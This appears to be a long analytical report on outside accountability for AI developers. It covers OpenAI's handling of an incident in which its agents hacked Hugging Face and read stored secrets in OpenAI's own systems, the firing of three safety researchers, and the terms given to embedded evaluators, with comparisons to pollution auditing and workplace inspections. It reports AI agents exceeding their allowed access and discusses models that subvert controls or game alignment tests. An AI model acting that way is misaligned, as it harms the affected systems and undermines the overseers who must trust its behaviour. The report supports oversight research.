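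Normalisation of deviance is plausible but harder to establish. By 27 June, agents had been using message boards for more than a month without obvious harm, and the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Their decision resembles those about the O-rings, but OpenAI has not explained the staff's reasoning. The staff may never have heard of the events in May, in which case they could not have grown used to them.

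OpenAI showed little sign of deliberate ignorance. Its staff investigated the alerts, fixed weaknesses they found and reported one to the outside supplier of the compromised service on 6 July. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and any company would want to know about such a breach.

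Two decisions still need a better explanation. Staff let the run continue on 27 June, and OpenAI resumed hacking evaluations two days after the discovery on 5 July. By then the company knew it had a serious problem and apparently believed it had fixed the fault. Stopping for longer would have delayed the assessment of a new model, so a sceptic could suspect that OpenAI had a motive to keep going. An investigator could test that suspicion by reading the on-call staff's messages and checking whether they stopped less important runs after similar alerts. The investigator could also ask who decided that research evaluations needed less monitoring of reasoning than coding did, and whether anybody objected.

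No outsider has published evidence on these points. OpenAI wrote the account of its response, and it accepts that with hindsight some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents, relying almost entirely on data from 7 July onwards. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and internal investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. California's lawsuit may produce the missing records. The published evidence supports the view that the ignorance was unintended, but most of it comes from OpenAI, which would look worse if the ignorance had been deliberate.

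### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, they broke the rules more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company has not published details. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that the company suspected them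 of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the researcher to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies him as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the attack from outside.

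The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. In her account, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. Korbak believes the real reason he was fired was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

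Outsiders cannot settle this. A leaker might use disappearing messages, but many people use them for privacy. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the designs it wants to protect. Both sides may be partly right. In a letter to OpenAI's leaders, the three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess". If the rules were unclear, staff could have broken them while believing they were doing their jobs.

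The three also wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three probably still hear from some of those colleagues, but they are also in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's current staff had not commented publicly, according to the newsletter thezvi. They may be frightened, they may believe the company, or a lawyer may have told them not to comment. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistle-blowers. Their letter is evidence of concern in Congress, but it doesn't show what employees think.

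The dismissals could discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is true. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have good reason to deny it, so staff cannot learn much from the denial. In Morrison and Milliken's theory, people keep quiet because of what they believe will happen to them, whether or not they are right. But OpenAI's staff were used to criticising the company openly. While he still worked there, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. If colleagues saw the company tolerate posts like that for years, they may be more likely than outsiders to believe its explanation.

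An anonymous survey of employees would be better evidence than anything published so far. A count of internal safety reports before and after October might also help, though a drop could mean either fewer problems or more fear of reporting them. At GM, an investigator's interviews revealed what Oakley had concluded from his predecessor's treatment only about a decade later.

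## When an outside audit finds what is there

The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack left some questions about OpenAI's part in it unanswered. An outsider with more time and wider access than they had could answer many of these, if she had good reason to report what she found.

### Facts, judge and consequence

External accountability means having to answer to someone outside the company who can obtain the facts, judge them independently and impose a consequence. Suppose an outsider visits Larkfield before the launch. If she cannot open the file that contains the biology score of 66, she has to rely on the weekly summary, which reads "testing complete". If she can open it but hopes for more work from Larkfield, she may call the score preliminary. And if she reports it plainly to people who have no power or reason to act, Larkfield can launch anyway.

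People use the word "audit" loosely for several arrangements that differ in these respects.

| Arrangement | Access to facts | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inspection | The law lets officials enter and demand records | A public official whom the company neither picks nor pays | Fines, orders or closure |
| Audit | Private records, under a contract or a legal requirement | An outside firm, which the company often picks and pays | A report to people who may act on it, such as investors or a regulator |
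| Commissioned test | Whatever the company hands over, often one model for a few days | An outside specialist who answers the company's question | Whatever the company decides |
| Consultancy | Possibly everything | An adviser who works for the company | None, since the client can ignore the advice |

A consultant may see more than anyone else in the table, because a company has little reason to hide things from someone who works for it. But that access doesn't make the company answerable to her. Publishing the findings can have consequences for the company even without a regulator, if customers or investors react, though nobody can count on that reaction.

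Much outside testing of AI models is closest to a commissioned test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before the model's release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then got four days. According to the reporting standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that such testing is rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power. SecureBio was free to publish the shortfall, though, which a consultant normally would not be.

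### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat, following an order from its High Court, has since 1996 required plants in its most polluting industries to hire an outside environmental auditor every year. Each plant chose its own auditor from an approved list and negotiated the fee. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent the results to the state regulator, which could order a plant to close. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. Competition had also pushed many fees below the cost of measuring pollution properly.

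*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the regulator at 473 plants. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own. Auditors received a fixed fee, large enough to cover proper measurements, from a common pool. An independent team repeated a random 20% of the readings soon afterwards, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

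The researchers also re-measured pollution at plants that stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit on particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the re-measurements found that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors passed at least 52 of every 100 plants when they should have failed them, so more than half of their 93 clean reports were false. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from a re-check, but honest readings would fall on both sides of the limit.

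Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. This drop is modest relative to the usual differences between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of it. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

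Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus began a year later, but its effect is also hard to separate because the auditors had by then had a year to learn that somebody was re-checking their work. A reformer who copied only one change could not count on the same results.

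Parts of the Gujarat package would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can check a pollution reading by taking a second one at the same chimney, but no instrument shows whether a model would deceive its developer, so there is no right answer on which to base a bonus for accuracy. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models. Evaluators could still be paid from a common pool, because that requires neither a known right answer nor a large number of evaluators.

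### How much an auditor takes on trust

An AI auditor may need to see more than a pollution auditor does, including models, training records, security arrangements and the minutes of meetings, and will usually see only some of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor checked and how much she accepted on the company's word. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but would also gain from more demand for it.

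At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current practice achieves. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they would take still less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

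At Larkfield, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the biology test on the new model and get 66. She could warn that this model is dangerous, but she would not know whether staff were already using a stronger one. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the test records, interview the biologist and discover that the score never reached the head of product. To reach AAL-3, she might have to check for herself that Larkfield had given her all the relevant records, and to reach AAL-4, she would have to be sure that Larkfield had not forged them.

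Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They say the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A company could therefore still deceive its auditors at either of the two lower levels.

Better access would not have helped in Gujarat, where auditors could already reach the chimneys and still reported false numbers. To address that problem, Brundage and colleagues separately propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could take away their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the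 accountants who audit public companies.

They also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model or its safeguards within days, so a report that was accurate when signed may soon mislead. They propose that each report state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while a company is using it internally. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert, and testing the model cannot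 reveal either.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to some of its staff, models and records. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

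| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval but subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, plus approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
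| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
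| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

By the three-part definition, Goodfire's role looks more like consultancy than audit. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, which may well make the models safer but does not make OpenAI accountable to anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens the role to contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

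Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, with METR in the top one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give it more access and freedom to publish after that review.

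### Who chooses the questions

Both companies chose their own evaluators, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The two arrangements differ more in how freely evaluators can choose what to investigate. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's overall level of risk, so METR has room to follow unexpected leads. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

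Apollo Research has the more specific task of testing four claims about subversion, which means a model trying to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. The claims, from OpenAI's list as quoted by Mowshowitz, are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is a sound way to set up an audit because the results could embarrass OpenAI. For example, a single clear attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim.

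The drawback is that evaluators may come across a problem outside the agreed claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI limits Apollo's access to those claims and to specific models and periods. Apollo would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate signs of trouble in any other model.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies do not make structured safety claims that anybody could cleanly prove or disprove. A model may do well in alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. Apollo's four claims partly address her concern because they are more precise than a general assurance that a model is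 safe. But the claim about strong tests depends on the quality of the tests, and an unsafe model could pass them if it recognised them.

Transluce's task addresses that problem, and the weak tests discussed earlier, most directly because Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests instead of accepting their scores. It will also be allowed to run some of its own. If OpenAI puts less effort into testing a model for deception than for coding, Transluce might notice, though it can review only selected alignment tests.

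### Records and conversations

Six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds information about model architecture for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share this information after internal approval when the need is serious. The six cannot share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

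An audit that excludes privileged material could miss a bad test result if the developer routed it through its lawyers, as companies have done with reports on data breaches. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, and any company would want to keep its legal advice private. But it would help METR if Anthropic agreed that test results and incident records are never privileged, whoever commissioned them.

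OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to refuse less.

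ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access", including source code, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers and engineers. The restrictions on those discussions have drawn the sharpest criticism. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but it can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

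Requiring the employer's approval for interviews would have made a difference at General Motors, where Valukas learned about the "GM nod" by interviewing employees. An engineer will probably be more careful about what she says if she knows her employer has to approve the conversation. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier, in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders.

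Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could publish that if it found the gap in the monitoring logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, and an auditor should look for a record anyway. But the rule works badly when the only evidence is somebody's memory, as is often the case when employees have ignored a warning.

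OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

### Who pays

None of the evaluators is in quite the same position as Gujarat's auditors. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. Transluce and its staff also take no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and temporary workspace.

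An evaluator that takes no fee can still have reasons to please the company. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that free use of AI companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI companies' staff. These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, since people with the right skills have often worked for the companies or alongside their staff. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but the evaluator still depends on the company for access.

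Accenture, the consulting firm that was Anthropic's first embedded partner, has a plainer conflict of interest. Its AI unit, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, while another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A harsh evaluation could hurt that business. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the conflict.

### What the developer can remove from a report

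Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. It cannot veto METR's findings, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories it set in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

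Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator for whatever they cannot check.

METR published a separate report on Anthropic on 5 November, after examining internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. Redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates,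 so readers may have to take some of its findings on trust.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors.

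METR's report kept its main conclusion after the redactions, although that conclusion was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. It was less awkward commercially, because rapid progress appeals to investors and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The report is therefore good evidence that METR can publish a substantial finding about Anthropic, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would tolerate one that could only harm it.

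OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. These two reasons can be hard to separate. If a new training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, the details would be a trade secret and would also embarrass OpenAI. Apollo could still tell readers how the missing evidence affected its conclusions.

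Transluce has accepted a stricter limit and cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet Apollo Research argues that some of the most serious risks may arise with such models, often long before release. OpenAI's fear of revealing unreleased products is legitimate, but delaying publication until release would have protected them nearly as well. Under the current rule, the public may never learn about a dangerous model that OpenAI decides not to release.

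The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. These incidents are a better argument for strict security, such as making evaluators use company computers, than for withholding the information from evaluators altogether.

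### Whether a finding can stop anything

None of the terms the companies and evaluators have announced lets an evaluator halt a training run or a release. Evaluators can publish their findings and tell people inside the company who have that power. Gujarat's auditors could not close a plant either, but their reports went to a regulator that could.

Transluce has the clearest route to such people. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can raise disagreements about access or redactions with the committee directly. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The committee would see what Transluce found in an internal model, but the public would not. This is still a check by OpenAI's own board, though the board might be better informed than it would have been without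 Transluce.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

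Apollo's team of six can still find a good deal in the four months it will have, given that three outsiders at OpenAI learned much about the Hugging Face attack in six days. But those three knew which event to investigate. A team searching for problems nobody has noticed has to choose where to look, and if it finds nothing, readers will need to know how much it covered.

### The September promise and the minimum conditions

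Six days after the companies made their September promises, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an industry group for evaluators, and many signatories work for organisations that would benefit from the letter's five conditions, but outsiders can use those conditions to judge the agreements.

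Both companies meet the condition that developers host several evaluators with different expertise. The results on independence are mixed. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. Accenture has other significant business with the developer it evaluates, and SecureBio lacks full editorial control because it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. METR and Transluce come much closer to meeting both requirements, apart from the redactions.

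The letter allows redactions, but only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI has a broader right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", and it bans publishing results about internal models, which the letter does not provide for. Transluce does have direct and prompt contact with the board, as the signatories wanted.

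They also asked for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties and to candid one-on-one conversations with staff. METR's arrangement at Anthropic nearly meets this standard, but it also excludes model architecture and privileged material, which the letter's exceptions don't cover. OpenAI's arrangements clearly fall short.

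Finally, the signatories wanted protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Donations give METR some of that protection. But an evaluator can still lose its access, and OpenAI's first agreements with Apollo and Transluce last only months or weeks. An evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to soften its findings, as Gujarat's auditors had. A longer agreement that the developer could not cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce that incentive.

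Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, yet two months later the organisation accepted terms below its minimum. Kokotajlo's point about bargaining power may explain this. Transluce may also have reasonably judged that a limited look at OpenAI's tests was better than none, especially since it could publish the limits.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports him on the substance. Mowshowitz also concludes that the agreements do not meet the promise, though he welcomes them and thinks OpenAI picked credible evaluators without being forced to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that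 such arrangements might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

OpenAI can still keep the promise. Apollo describes its pilot as a first step towards broader rights. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their own pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with wider access, but they have not yet settled the details.

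## Does outside pressure change practice or only paperwork?

If OpenAI gave its outside evaluators everything they asked for, its engineers could still build and test models exactly as before while a small team answered their questions. Researchers have spent decades studying whether companies under outside pressure change how they work or only how they look. Most of this research concerns factories, chemical plants and hospitals, where someone can count injuries or measure pollution.

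### Compliance on paper

Symbolic compliance means adopting the policies, positions and documents a rule requires without changing how the work is done. If a new law required Larkfield to appoint a safety officer and write a testing policy, it could do both within a week. It would have obeyed the law even if the officer never saw a test score and the testers never opened the policy.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. They said organisations then keep these procedures separate from daily work so that they don't interfere with it.

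Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in 1992. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do about it, so many set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures to show they were trying. In later work, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them. If a law required AI developers to carry out "appropriate testing", they could similarly help to decide what counted as appropriate.

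Symbolic compliance doesn't require bad faith, since Larkfield's safety officer may sincerely believe she is making a difference. Some structures, however, do change practice. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and found that diversity training did little to bring women and black employees into management, while making a specific person or committee responsible for the results did much more.

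### Safety culture and how to recognise it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats risk when no rule or inspector is forcing it to act. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the United Nations' nuclear agency, introduced the term after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In 1991, INSAG defined a good safety culture as one in which the characteristics and attitudes of both organisations and individuals make safety an overriding priority, so that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

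In 1997 the psychologist James Reason made the idea more concrete by describing an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know what could make it fail. This requires a reporting culture, in which staff report their own mistakes and near misses. Staff will do that only in a just culture, which does not punish honest mistakes but makes clear which behaviour is unacceptable. The General Motors employees who took no notes at safety meetings were not working in a reporting culture.

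Companies often measure safety culture with anonymous questionnaires about matters such as whether managers put safety before deadlines. High scores are weak evidence because employees know which answer the company wants, and those who are afraid of their managers may not trust a promise of anonymity. People who have gradually got used to a danger will also sincerely report that all is well, as NASA's managers probably would have before the Challenger launch. Sharon Clarke combined many such surveys in 2006 and found a weak link between scores and accidents, though the link was more reliable in studies that surveyed staff before the accidents happened. A low score is more informative than a high one because employees have less reason to fake it.

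It is better to look at what a company does. A change is more likely to be real if the company gives something up to make it, keeps it after attention fades, and extends it to work that no inspector checks.

Cost matters because good and bad companies alike will adopt a gesture that costs little. In a 2008 working paper on pollution, Toffel and Short draw on the economic theory of signals, which holds that a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones cannot afford to fake it. A code of conduct does not meet that standard, but Larkfield would meet it by postponing a launch to repeat its biology test properly.

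Larkfield would pass the time test if it still ran the biology test properly two models later, when no journalist was asking about it. To pass the last test, it would have to go further, for example by looking for hazards that no law or auditor had mentioned. This test is the hardest of the three to fake and the hardest for an outsider to apply.

The cost test can mislead. Adding a space for scores to Larkfield's weekly summary would cost almost nothing and might do more good than the safety officer. Where researchers can count injuries, they can use those counts instead of the expense to judge whether a change was real.

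### Random safety inspections

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. Such workplaces tend to be unusually dangerous, which can make inspections look harmful. But injuries also tend to fall after an exceptionally bad year even without an inspection, which can make inspections look effective. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from AISP, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that standard statistical methods can therefore produce highly inaccurate results.

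Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, which happened to let researchers measure the inspections' effects. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of the randomly chosen companies with 409 that the agency had not inspected. The researchers matched each chosen company with the one closest in size in the same industry and region. All the companies had a single site and at least ten employees.

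The inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than expected from the comparison group, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, as long as the researchers tracked it. They used insurance claims instead of companies' own injury logs because inspectors often order companies to keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise.

Levine found no sign that inspections drove companies out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of about 8%.

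This was not quite a true experiment. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they found similar companies themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip companies on the list, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate" in a review with the same title as the study. It also noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

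The same three researchers have since studied a federal programme that did assign inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) reports that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a 9% reduction. Several studies from the 1970s to the early 1990s had found no effect, but none of them used random inspections. It is now fairly safe to say that inspections prevent some injuries and that the benefit lasts for years.

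Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries in Pennsylvania factories fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a fine. They found no such effect after inspections without fines, or in factories with fewer than 20 or more than 250 workers. Fined factories have more problems to fix, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the possibility of a penalty matters more than the visit itself.

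John Mendeloff and Wayne Gray (2005) came closest to testing whether inspections affect hazards that nobody checks. They compared injuries that specific safety rules are meant to prevent with injuries the rules hardly address, such as strained backs. Both kinds fell after inspections with fines, most likely because a fine makes managers pay more attention to safety in general. If managers had only fixed the faults inspectors listed, the second kind of injury should have stayed about the same.

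### Press releases about safety violations

Publicity can affect both the company in the news and other companies that want to avoid such coverage. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured the effect on those other companies. In 2009, the federal agency OSHA began issuing a press release whenever it found violations that carried a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

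OSHA issues a press release when it fines a workplace $41,000 but not when it fines one $39,000, though the two workplaces are probably much alike. Johnson used this cut-off to study how press releases affected other nearby workplaces in the same industry. Where OSHA had issued a release, inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at these neighbours, and their workers had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

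The evidence suggests that employers were mainly worried about their workers, who might demand higher pay, organise or leave. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research that the effect may weaken as unions lose power and local newspapers close. AI developers might be more exposed to this pressure than most employers because they compete fiercely for a small number of skilled researchers who can easily find work elsewhere.

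But Johnson's result does not show that publicity would encourage a developer to test its models. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, so an employer could avoid bad publicity only by fixing the hazards before the inspectors came. Only Larkfield can find most of the faults in its unreleased model, so it can reduce the risk of bad publicity by not looking, as the earlier whistle-blower example showed. Publicity therefore works best when somebody outside the company can also find the faults.

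Press releases are also cheap only because OSHA has already paid for the inspections behind them. Without inspectors, it would soon have had no new violations to announce.

### The chemical industry's promises to itself

Companies sometimes respond to public pressure by agreeing on rules of their own. The effects of such schemes are easy to overestimate. Levine gives the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members report far fewer injuries than other companies in their industries. A company needs a below-average injury rate to join and stay in, so members would report fewer injuries even if the programme achieved nothing.

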